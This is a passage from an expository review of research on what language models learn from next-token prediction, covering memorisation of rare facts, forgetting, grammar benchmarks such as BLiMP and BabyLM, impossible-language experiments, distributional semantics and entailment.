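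Pan and colleagues also trained networks on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and tested them on PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure facts. Again, larger networks recalled rarer facts, while small ones failed on them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the team used the popularity of each answer to estimate how often the fact occurred.

### How training lets small models forget

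These theorems describe the best possible predictor, and training by small adjustments might not find it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examine what happens during training. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who compared code length with benchmark scores.) They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula for the loss of a network with P parameters trained on D tokens:

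loss = L₀ + A/P^0.46 + B/D^0.51

L₀ is the irreducible part, and A and B are constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but the middle one remains, and doubling the number of parameters reduces it by only about 27%. If the formula holds that far, which the authors caution it may not, a small network never learns some patterns in the text, no matter how much data it is trained on.

They then studied small networks trained on a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks, some common and some rare. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the amount of signal the feature explains. This is the savings formula for the case where every feature takes up the same space.

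In another experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and then brought it back. Narrow networks learned some of the task at each return, but lost it again as updates from the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept more of it and built on it the next time. Updates from a task become weak once the network has fitted it, and only a wide network has the capacity to fit all the common tasks. A narrow network keeps adjusting to the common tasks and overwrites what it has just learned about the rare one.

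Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They added new tasks to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The experimenters controlled how often each task appeared, so they didn't have to estimate frequencies in web text.

### What fine-tuning changes

Pan and colleagues extend their account to fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller dataset. Suppose a model has learned from N sentences and then trains on n questions and answers about facts from the same source. The new format is a small syntax, so its share of the redundancy falls quickly, at about 1/n. The share due to facts is already small, about N^(α−1), because N is large. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning the format, which takes relatively few examples.

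The authors call this derivation "somewhat heuristic". It assumes that the choice of template is independent of the fact, although in their model the kind of fact determines which templates are available.

They also tested what happens when fine-tuning adds new facts. They took networks filled to different fractions of their capacity and taught them about new people, either in question-and-answer form or in the same kind of prose as before. In both cases they mixed in some of the original training text to limit forgetting. All the networks learned the new facts perfectly. Accuracy on the old facts, in percent, was as follows:

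| How full the network was | New facts as questions and answers | New facts as prose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 90% | 93.25 | 96.5 |
| 100% | 89.9 | 94.5 |
| 120% | 78.5 | 85.1 |

A network filled beyond its capacity was presumably already missing some facts before the new ones were added, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the decline within each column. Pan and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format takes up capacity that had held old facts. This fits the numbers, but they did not directly measure what the capacity was used for.

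### Compression inside the network

Code length measures how well a model compresses text, but not what its internal activations retain. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this by estimating how many bits of information the activations carry about the preceding tokens, called complexity, and about the following tokens, called expressivity. The ratio of expressivity to complexity equals 1 when the activations keep only the information about the past that helps predict the future. This idea comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of lossy compression.

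Researchers followed the 1-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 through training, using 10,000 samples of web text. The two larger models first gained information about both past and future. Roughly when the loss levelled off, they began to shed information about the past and move towards a ratio of 1. The smallest model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. It also kept more information about single tokens and less about their context than the larger models. This fits the explanation that models learn common patterns first because those patterns reduce the loss more, since single tokens recur far more often than combinations. However, the study did not separate common facts from rare ones.

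Not all other models behaved this way. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also did not approach the bound. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to too little data, since Pythia was trained on only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo2.

Conklin and colleagues plot 75 finished open-weight models and describe them as clustering near the bound, without giving a single figure for the remaining gap. The models lie nearer the bound when the estimate uses sequences of three or four tokens than when it uses single tokens. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because long sequences are rare in a sample. If each occurred only once, the estimates for past and future would be nearly equal whatever the model had learned. Some of the four-token estimates cross the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to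 noise.

The bound is a simplification. Computing the true information-bottleneck limit is infeasible for large vocabularies, so Conklin and colleagues use a straight line on which complexity equals expressivity. The true limit can lie below this line, and models are then closer to optimal than the ratio suggests. Because errors are possible in both directions, the result is stronger evidence for a trend towards compression in larger models than for the abstract's claim that they are "optimally compressed".

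The ratio has some practical value. Across 47 models, the ratio estimated from single tokens had a correlation of 0.52 with average benchmark scores, while expressivity alone had almost no correlation with them. But the theory behind the ratio is contested. Earlier work on simpler networks found that the compression phase can depend on the network's activation function and that networks can generalise without this phase.

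### The order in real training runs

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimates when models learn each token and finds that they learn more frequent tokens earlier, with only small local exceptions. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) finds that models learn the form of one family of English constructions before its meaning.

These correlations cannot show that frequency sets the order of learning, because common words also tend to be short and easy in other ways. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) goes beyond correlation by changing the training data. Models learned to compare entities in three phases, and the mix of data determined which phases appeared and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text.

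The evidence that models learn common patterns first is less clear for facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports that accuracy on low-frequency facts leveled off relatively early. If models learned facts in order of frequency, accuracy on rare ones should keep rising late in training. An early plateau fits better with a capacity limit that keeps models from ever storing facts below a certain frequency. Some of the early gain may also come from learning which answers are plausible, which improves a model's guesses about facts it has not stored.

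*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts using a more accurate count of how often the training text mentions each entity. Its model acquired knowledge in the first 20,000 training steps, then kept learning and forgetting facts, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. The savings formula doesn't explain why a model would lose a fact it has already stored while the data stays the same. Interference between updates, as in the narrow networks of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, may have caused the losses, but nobody has shown this.

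## How prediction rewards grammar

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "The keys to the cabinet are". If it gives "are" a probability of 0.40, its loss on that token is −log₂ 0.40, or about 1.32 bits. Raising the probability to 0.95 reduces the loss to about 0.07 bits.

To save this much reliably, the model has to predict "are" only where it fits. A model that always gave "are" a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of at least 4.3 bits at "The key to the cabinets is". Matching the verb to the nearest noun works better. Suppose that "is" and "are" are the only options, and that in 90% of sentences the nearest noun has the same number (singular or plural) as the subject. A model that uses only the nearest noun does best by giving 0.9 to the form that matches it. Its average loss is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for giving each form 0.5, but its loss on "The keys to the cabinet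 are" is 3.3 bits. A model that identifies the subject and gives the matching form 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits every time.

The nearest-noun rule therefore achieves more than half of the possible reduction in loss, although it is the wrong rule. The right rule does better only on sentences where the two nouns differ in number. Counting words does not identify the right noun in these sentences, because "keys" is the second word of "The keys to the cabinet are" and the third of "The old keys to the cabinet are". A clause can also put more than one noun between "keys" and the verb, as in "The keys that the captain left on the cabinet are". In all these sentences, "keys" is the main noun of the subject phrase, so a model with low loss on all of them must somehow keep track of phrases.

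### How token statistics reveal a grammar

Phrases are not marked in the text, so a model can only infer them from which tokens occur together. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) work out how much text this takes for an artificial language. They use a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rules. Each rule replaces one symbol with a string of others, with some probability. In a grammar of English, one rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase", and another might replace "noun phrase" with "the keys". Only the words at the end of this process appear in the text, and the symbols above them are hidden variables.

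The grammars are much more regular than English. The main example has three levels of rules, with 32 symbols at each level. Every symbol has eight equally likely expansions into a pair of symbols one level down, and no two symbols share an expansion. Three levels of pairs give each sentence eight tokens, and the network has to predict the eighth from the other seven.

The eighth token correlates most strongly with the seventh, since both come from the same parent symbol. It correlates less with the fifth and sixth, which share only a grandparent with it, and least with the first four. A small sample also contains chance correlations, which hide the weak ones. With v symbols per level, m expansions per symbol and s symbols in each expansion, the number of sentences needed to detect a correlation that passes through level ℓ is

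P(ℓ) = v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

In the example, this gives about 340 sentences for the first level, 22,000 for the second and 1.4 million for the third. Each level takes m² = 64 times as much data as the one before.

Once a learner can detect a correlation, it can use it to recover a hidden symbol. Pairs of tokens that have the same correlations with the last token probably come from the same symbol, so the learner can group them. In English, "the keys" and "some boats" tend to come before the same words, while "the key" and "a boat" tend to come before others. A learner that groups phrases by what follows them has in effect found the category of plural noun phrases without labels. It can then repeat the procedure with the groups in place of the words. This takes far less data than storing strings, which would require seeing all of the roughly 67 million different eight-token sentences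 that the grammar produces.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such sentences and found that the loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted amounts of data. When they shortened the context, the later steps disappeared. They also tested a convolutional network whose layers matched the levels of the grammar by replacing one expansion of a hidden symbol with another. After enough training data for that level, some activations in deeper layers hardly changed, which means they encoded the symbol rather than the particular tokens that expressed it.

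The evidence from real text is thinner. Cagnetta and Wyart used Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, with single characters as tokens. In Shakespeare, correlations fell with distance at a rate that implies doubling the usable range should take about seven times as much text. The loss for each context length levelled off about where this predicted. That supports the link between data and distance, but correlations between characters also come from spelling, and a curve that levels off does not show that the network built a tree. Cagnetta and Wyart have not proved that ordinary training follows the grouping strategy. They also cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler, non-hierarchical source, and networks did not consistently learn the hierarchical one.

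### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

A direct test of grammar is whether a model prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg ran this test on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time and were then the standard architecture for language. Networks trained to predict whether the verb was singular or plural made few mistakes. Networks trained on next-word prediction made many more when a noun of the other number stood between subject and verb, and the researchers concluded that prediction alone was too weak a signal for this kind of grammar. Results from larger models trained on more text have since considerably weakened that conclusion.

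Most later tests use minimal pairs. These are two sentences that differ in one feature, and only one of the sentences is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Comparing two sentences is necessary because the probability of a single sentence depends mostly on its topic and words. For example, "I want English food" is grammatical but had a very low probability.

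The best-known collection is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates and covering topics such as agreement ("Mary likes her bike" against "Mary like her bike"), the form of questions, and where words like "ever" may appear. Random guessing would score 0.50. To get a human baseline, they asked 20 paid judges to choose between sentences, using five pairs from each set. A single judge agreed with the intended answer almost 90% of the time, and the judges' combined answers scored 0.96.

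Models with a large training corpus now score highly on BLiMP, but they read far more text than any person. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits the training text to 10 or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compare its winners and related models. They cite an estimate that children have heard roughly 50 million words by the age of five, when their syntax is much like an adult's. These are some of the BLiMP scores they collect:

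| Model | What it sees when predicting a word | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Earlier words only | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MiniBERTa | Words on both sides | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT | Words on both sides | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT | Trained in both ways | 0.71 or 0.81 | 0.86 |

(For GPT-BERT at 10 million words, Bazin and colleagues give 0.81 in their discussion and 0.71 in their list of scores.) The rows differ in training text as well as method, so they can be compared only roughly. Only GPT-2 in this table was trained purely on next-token prediction, and with twice as many words as a five-year-old has encountered, it gets only halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Most of the models also went through their text between three and ten times, so the word budget understates how much text they processed.

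Models do much worse on harder constructions. PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs, covers the constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar from data alone. GPT-2 scored 0.65 on it after training on 10 million words from a corpus of mostly transcribed speech, and 0.69 after 50 million. It did hardly better than chance on the pairs about forming questions.

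Questions show why prediction might fail to teach the right rule. To turn "The captain can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner might conclude that the first auxiliary verb always moves, which works for nearly every question a child hears. But the structural rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary, so "The captain who can swim will help" becomes "Will the captain who can swim help?", not "Can the captain who swim will help?". In an experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, a transformer trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children followed the structural rule in 26% of such cases, and an LSTM did so in 15%. Sentences that separate the two rules are so rare that both rules give nearly the same loss, and a network may keep the simpler one. The nearest-noun problem is similar, but far more sentences correct that mistake.

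Training on text meant for children did not clearly help models learn grammar. Two GPT-2 models, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text, both scored 0.61 on BLiMP. But on PoSH-Bench, training on the speech-heavy corpus gave better results than training on Wikipedia at every size.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models neither refute nor confirm the view that children need innate, language-specific constraints. That seems right, because the scores measure particular architectures trained on particular amounts of data, and small changes to the architecture can improve them. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, gave small transformers a form of forgetting in which the influence of earlier words faded with distance. The loss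 got worse when the fading began immediately. When the most recent three to seven words stayed intact and only older ones faded, both the loss and the BLiMP score improved, consistently across ten random starting points and at both BabyLM sizes. But the same networks became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so better grammar did not make them more like human readers in general.

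### Parse trees inside the network

A network that chooses the right verb form has somehow identified the subject. Many researchers have looked in its activations for something like a parse tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. One common version learns to map each word's activations to a point, so that the distance between two points matches the number of steps between the words in the tree. Linking the closest points then gives a tree, which is scored by the share of its links that are correct. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the link that matters for agreement is between "keys" and "are".

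Probes of this kind recover much of the tree from many models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models whose trees are easier to recover also do better on grammar. It compared scores from three kinds of syntax probe with accuracy on BLiMP across 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the probe just described, tree scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, they accounted for less than 1%, and the slope was slightly negative.

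Only one of BLiMP's grammatical categories gave a significant result, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result. They also trained a control probe, which measures how similar two words are in general, regardless of sentence structure, and it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

They then checked single sentences from four difficult sets for whether the probe found the link that mattered and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated outcomes would match 50% of the time if either was correct half the time, so the probe's success gave little indication of the model's.

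This result undermines the common inference that if a probe can read a parse tree in a model's activations, the model uses that tree to produce grammatical sentences. Activations contain a lot of information that later layers may ignore. Models might still represent syntax internally, but in a form that these probes miss, or they might divide sentences differently from the linguists' annotation that the probes learned to reproduce. Agarwal and colleagues also did not alter any activations to see whether the output changed, which would test more directly whether the model uses the information in them.

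Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made such a change in small GPT-2 models in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained the models on a version of English in which a separate marker after the verb shows whether it is singular or plural. Then they took two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied activations from the plural sentence into the singular one, one position and one layer at a time. Up to about the third layer, copying the activations at the subject switched the prediction to the plural marker. In later layers, copying the activations at the last word before the marker had this effect, so the network had moved the information to the position where it predicts the marker.

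This is good evidence that the network uses the subject's number. It is weaker evidence about how the network finds the subject, because the subject and verb were in the same positions in every test sentence, and a network could handle those sentences without a syntax tree.

### The dispute over impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others object that a network that learns English grammar from text explains nothing about human language if it would learn any other system just as easily. Human languages seem to share certain limits, which a theory of human language should explain. Many have rules that depend on phrases, for example, but linguists know of none with a rule such as "put the negation after the third word". In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull called language models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

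Kallini and colleagues set out to test this claim, for which they found little published evidence. They altered the BabyLM text to create languages that no human could plausibly acquire, and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each, with five random starting points per language. There were three families:

- Shuffled languages reorder each sentence, either at random, by a fixed scheme for every sentence length, or only within small windows.
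- Reversed languages turn round the whole sentence or its last part.
- "Hop" languages move the number marker to a place four words or four tokens after the verb. English-like "He clean S his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

English had the lowest perplexity (2 to the power of the loss in bits) throughout training. Random shuffling gave the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which were easier to predict when the window was smaller. The reversed languages had perplexity close to that of their control. The differences were tiny for the hop languages, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone. GPT-2 learned to predict a marker four words after the verb, but less well than one directly after it.

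Random shuffling raises the entropy of the text, which accounts for part of this ranking regardless of how well a model learns. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so identifying one chosen at random takes nearly 22 bits, and no learner can reduce that number. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes the related criticism that the hardest language was merely random, while the networks easily learned several others that children supposedly could not.

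The fixed shuffles and the reversals are better evidence. Each English sentence corresponds to exactly one rearranged sentence, so the entropy stays the same, and a perfect predictor would have the same loss on the original and rearranged text. Any gap in loss must come from how well the network learned. Kallini and colleagues found a large gap for fixed shuffles and a small one for reversals.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects specifically to the hop test. Linguists say that human languages avoid rules based on counting but allow rules based on phrases, even when the related words are far apart. The hop test compares a marker four words from the verb with one right next to it, so a network might do worse on the first because of the distance. Hunter suggests comparing the counting rule with one that puts the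 marker at the end of the verb's object. The counting language would have "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", and the phrase-based one "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". Both rules separate the marker from the verb, but only the first requires counting. He admits that building such a corpus is difficult, because linguists disagree about where some phrases end.

Attempts to repeat the main result have produced conflicting answers. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of each. GPT-2 usually learned the altered version as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Perplexity varied far more between languages than between original and altered versions. They left out random shuffling, the alteration that would have produced the most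 trivial difference. They appear to have trained only one model per condition, judging by their computing time of about an hour for each of 81 models, so small differences in either direction may be noise. Their hop test also has the flaw that Hunter describes, since it compares a marker next to the verb with one three tokens later.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found the opposite, with a final loss of 0.83 on natural text, 1.63 on a language with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text. It also had one run per condition. The gap for reversed text is surprisingly large compared with the small one Kallini and colleagues found, and may be partly due to the dataset or the set-up.

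*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) tested existing multilingual models instead of training new ones, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. It also criticises Kallini and colleagues for ranking their languages as more or less impossible without a linguistic reason for the order. It acknowledges that its own test is weakened because a pattern that is impossible in one language may occur in another language in the model's training data.

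Kallini and colleagues offer an explanation based on information locality rather than grammar. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Shuffling a whole sentence scatters these words, shuffling within a small window moves them only slightly, and reversing the sentence leaves every distance the same. The more a change disrupts these distances, the harder the resulting language is to learn. This explanation also fits Cagnetta and Wyart's theory, in which distant correlations take much more data to detect, and the improvement that Thamma and Heilbron got by making distant words fade.

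On this explanation, Chomsky's claim is too strong as stated, because some rearrangements of English are harder than English for a network trained to predict text, even when they are equally predictable in principle. But a preference for nearby words would not rule out a language whose rules require counting to three. Hunter's comparison would measure whether counting is harder for networks than phrase structure at equal distances, which the hop experiments have not settled so far.

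## How prediction captures meaning, and how far

Grammar rules out "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but it allows almost any adjective after "are". "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet are hungry" are equally grammatical. A model that gives "hungry" as much probability as "missing" has a higher prediction loss on such sentences, because people write about missing keys far more often than hungry ones. To reduce that loss, the model has to treat keys as things that can go missing but don't get hungry.

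Training text gives a language model the word "keys" and the words around it, but no actual keys. Linguists call the study of meaning through surrounding words distributional semantics. In 1954, Zellig Harris proposed that a theory of meaning could use data on which sentences occur together, and linguists have argued ever since about how much of meaning this method can capture.

### Words that share contexts

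"Trout" and "salmon" appear after many of the same phrases, such as "she caught a", and before many of the same words, such as "swam" and "spawned". A network that represents the two words by similar vectors (lists of numbers) can apply what it learns from a sentence about trout to a sentence about salmon, so it doesn't have to learn the patterns they share separately for each word.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, work out where such vectors come from in a simplified model of training. Their example uses sentences of the form "The organism that … is …". In a cut-down version with four contexts and four words, a 1 means that the word follows the context somewhere in the corpus, and a 0 means that it never does:

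| Context: "The organism that …" | dog | trout | oak | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves about | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| makes food from sunlight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| keeps its body warm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lives in water | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to subtract each row's average from its entries. The first row becomes 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, and the third becomes 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, then splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, or factors. Each factor has one number for every word, one for every context, and a singular value that measures its strength. Two factors reproduce this table exactly:

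| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| dog | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| trout | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| oak | −0.50 | 0 |
| tulip | −0.50 | 0 |
| moves about | 0.63 | 0 |
| makes food from sunlight | −0.63 | 0 |
| keeps its body warm | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| lives in water | 0.32 | −0.71 |

Factor 1 separates animals from plants, and factor 2 separates the dog from the trout. Multiplying the three numbers for each factor and adding the results recovers an entry in the table. For "dog" after "keeps its body warm", factor 1 gives 1.58 × 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.25 and factor 2 gives 1.00 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50, for a total of 0.75. With factor 1 alone, "trout" would also get 0.25 in that context, so a model that had learned only this factor would predict an animal but not which one. "Oak" and "tulip" get identical numbers because their entries match in every context in the table.

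A language model's last step computes a score for each word by multiplying a vector for the word and a vector for the context number by number and adding up the results. It then converts the scores to probabilities. To keep lowering the loss, training has to push the scores of words that never follow a context further and further below those of words that do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis, building on the mathematics of *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), show that in the long run the word and context vectors line up with the factors of the centred table, even though the network is never given this table. How often a word follows a context affects only a part of the scores that stays finite, so in the limit it matters only whether the word ever follows.

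Several assumptions stand between this result and a real model:

- The context vectors can take any value. In a real model the network has to compute them from the words, which restricts the possibilities.
- Training goes on indefinitely. The mathematics represents this with a penalty on large vectors that shrinks to zero.
- Each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.
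- The centred table stands in for the exact pattern that the scores approach. A proof exists only for symmetric cases, and experiments support the rest.

The theory also predicts that strong factors, those with large singular values, are learned first. The time a factor takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value, so in the example the difference between dog and trout takes 1.58 times as long to appear as the difference between animals and plants. The proof uses squared error, but a two-layer transformer trained with the usual cross-entropy loss behaved similarly. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and learned properties such as living in water between epochs 40 and 200. Strong factors are shared by many contexts, so this is another case of models learning common patterns first.

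The factors are harder to interpret on real text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia, and most single factors matched no recognisable concept. Groups of words with the same pattern of plus and minus signs on the top five to seven factors made more sense, and included past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Only some of the 32 patterns possible with five factors, or the 128 possible with seven, gave coherent groups, and these were mostly grammatical. The word vectors of GPT-2, which was trained on far more varied text, gave groups that had more to do with meaning.

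Words can also appear in similar contexts without having similar meanings. "Port" and "starboard" follow nearly all the same phrases, but they refer to opposite sides of a ship. A model can tell them apart only through the contexts that differ, such as sentences about which side carries the red light.

### Sentence structure and the meaning of verbs

"Trout" tends to occur near "river" and "net", but "think" can occur in sentences about any topic. "Think" is distinctive because a whole clause can follow it, as in "I think the ship sank". In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children use such sentence patterns to work out what verbs mean, a hypothesis known as syntactic bootstrapping.

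Researchers can remove sentence patterns from a model's training text, which they cannot do with the speech a child hears. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on three versions of a text of about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. The first version was the original. The second kept the sentence order but replaced words around the verb, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". The third kept the words but shuffled their order. They then tested the models on minimal pairs, which were sentences in normal word order that differed only in the verb. The two verbs in each pair had similar frequencies.

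For verbs, shuffling the word order did more damage than replacing the surrounding words. Compared with training on the original text, shuffling lowered accuracy by 9 points on mental verbs such as "think" and "want", and by 5 points on physical verbs such as "push" and "eat". A model with a different architecture and training objective showed the same ranking. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nouns, replacing the surrounding words did more damage than shuffling. Shuffling may destroy more information, or handicap models that later face sentences in normal order, but neither effect explains why the result reversed for nouns.

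Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, found the same ranking for verbs in speech to children, adult conversation, Wikipedia, and a collection of mostly published writing. For speech to children, accuracy was 92.9% after normal training and 13 points lower after shuffling. The replacements changed only about a tenth of the words in speech and about a quarter in writing, so the replacements and the shuffling did not damage the text equally.

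In all these tests, a model counts as having learned a verb if it can tell where the verb belongs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a verb's distribution is a reliable proxy for its meaning. That is reasonable for "eat", but the tests don't show whether a model can draw any conclusion from a sentence that contains the verb.

### How entailment leaves a trace

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The captain sold two ships" entails "The captain sold a ship". Entailment can hold between false sentences too, so a model could handle it perfectly without any information about what the captain did.

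People choose what to say next partly by what they have already said. After "The captain sold two ships", the sentence "The captain sold no ships" would be a contradiction and "The captain sold a ship" would be pointless, while "One was a schooner" adds something. A model that predicts the next sentence well therefore has an incentive to register these relations. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, made this exact. They assumed speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Such a speaker, having said x, says y with a probability proportional to

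exp(information that y adds after x − cost of saying y)

Writing $ for the end of the text, their test computes

score = [log p(xy) − log p(x$)] − [log p(yy) − log p(y$)]

For a single speaker, the first bracket is the information that y adds after x, minus the difference in cost between saying y and stopping. The second bracket has y in place of x, and since y adds no information after itself, only the cost difference remains. Subtracting the second bracket from the first cancels the costs and leaves the information that y adds after x. This score is zero when x entails y and positive otherwise. The probabilities of an ideal language model trained on text from such speakers therefore encode which sentences entail which, even though the text has no entailment labels.

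Real people and models may not fit either assumption. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs. The score separated entailed from unentailed sentences better than chance and better than a baseline based only on sentence length. Models that predicted ordinary web text better, as measured by fewer bits per byte, generally did better on the test. During the training of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, its results on three of the collections all rose sharply at around one billion tokens.

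But entailed sentences were more probable than the others, although the theory predicts they should be less probable. The predicted direction did hold for sentences whose entailments depend on "and" and "or". To find out why, the researchers searched ordinary text for sentences already entailed by the five sentences before them. These made up 0.24% of Wikipedia and 1.88% of a news collection. By the researchers' rough estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce one such sentence in about 22,000. People repeat themselves for good reasons, for instance when they explain something.

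The result supports the general idea that relations of meaning affect the probability of text, but it counts against this particular theory of how. Some of the effect may also come from repeated words rather than meaning, because an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it. A baseline based on length would not account for this.

### A construction whose meaning comes late

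Researchers can use the rare phrase "let alone" to separate what a model learns about form from what it learns about meaning. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. "Much less", "not to mention" and "never mind" work the same way, and linguists call them all paired-focus constructions. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tested 36 models on these constructions and found that the models learn their form before their meaning.

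The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" to the same sentence with "harder". They measured this twice, once after a sentence with "let alone" and once after the same sentence with "or", and counted an example as correct only if "let alone" made the preference stronger. Otherwise a model could pass just by knowing that huge rocks are harder to lift. The researchers also swapped the rocks. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift, and a model that has learned the construction should shift towards that conclusion.

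Even the smallest models did well on the form, including the fact that "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd without a negation. Models with fewer than roughly 400 million parameters generally scored at or below chance on the meaning. A few models of about that size reached 90%, and most larger ones beat chance. No model trained on a human-scale amount of text, as in the BabyLM challenge, showed any grasp of the meaning. Such models are usually also small, and only parameter count had a significant effect in the joint statistical analysis, so the results do not establish that too little text was the cause.

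In Pythia's training, accuracy on the form of "let alone" peaked early, and general grammar scores levelled off before accuracy on its meaning rose above chance. The model eventually shifted its predictions in the right direction even for the absurd sentences. Rarity probably explains some of the delay, since the phrase occurs about three times per million tokens in Pythia's training text, and predicting it better reduces the total loss only slightly. The form is just as rare, but its rules overlap with those of common conjunctions and negation, whereas the meaning also requires an idea of which things are harder than others. Gains on the meaning correlated with gains on a test of physical relations (0.48), although this does not show that one caused the other.

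Padovani and colleagues observed the opposite order. After one pass through speech to children, their models chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but scored under 60% on subject–verb agreement. The two studies tested different things. Choosing between "sit" and "try" in a sentence about a stool mostly requires knowing which words go together, while agreement across a relative clause requires a good deal of grammar. Models learned the form of "let alone" before its meaning, but that order isn't a general rule of training.

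### Keeping track of a described situation

Training on longer texts rewards a model for keeping track of what happens in them. Suppose a key in a story starts in the cabinet, the mate moves it to the chest, and the text later continues "the captain found the key in the". If the next word is "chest", a model that gives "cabinet" and "chest" a probability of ½ each has a loss of 1 bit, while a model that has kept track of the key and gives "chest" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits.

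Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for such tracking in 2021, using short texts about beakers of coloured liquid and about a text adventure game. Their networks had first learned to restore damaged text, a task closely related to next-token prediction. Linear probes on the activations could often detect whether a given beaker was empty by the end of the passage. The researchers then replaced the part of the encoding that described one beaker with the matching part from a passage in which someone had emptied it. The network then tended to continue the original passage as if that beaker were empty.

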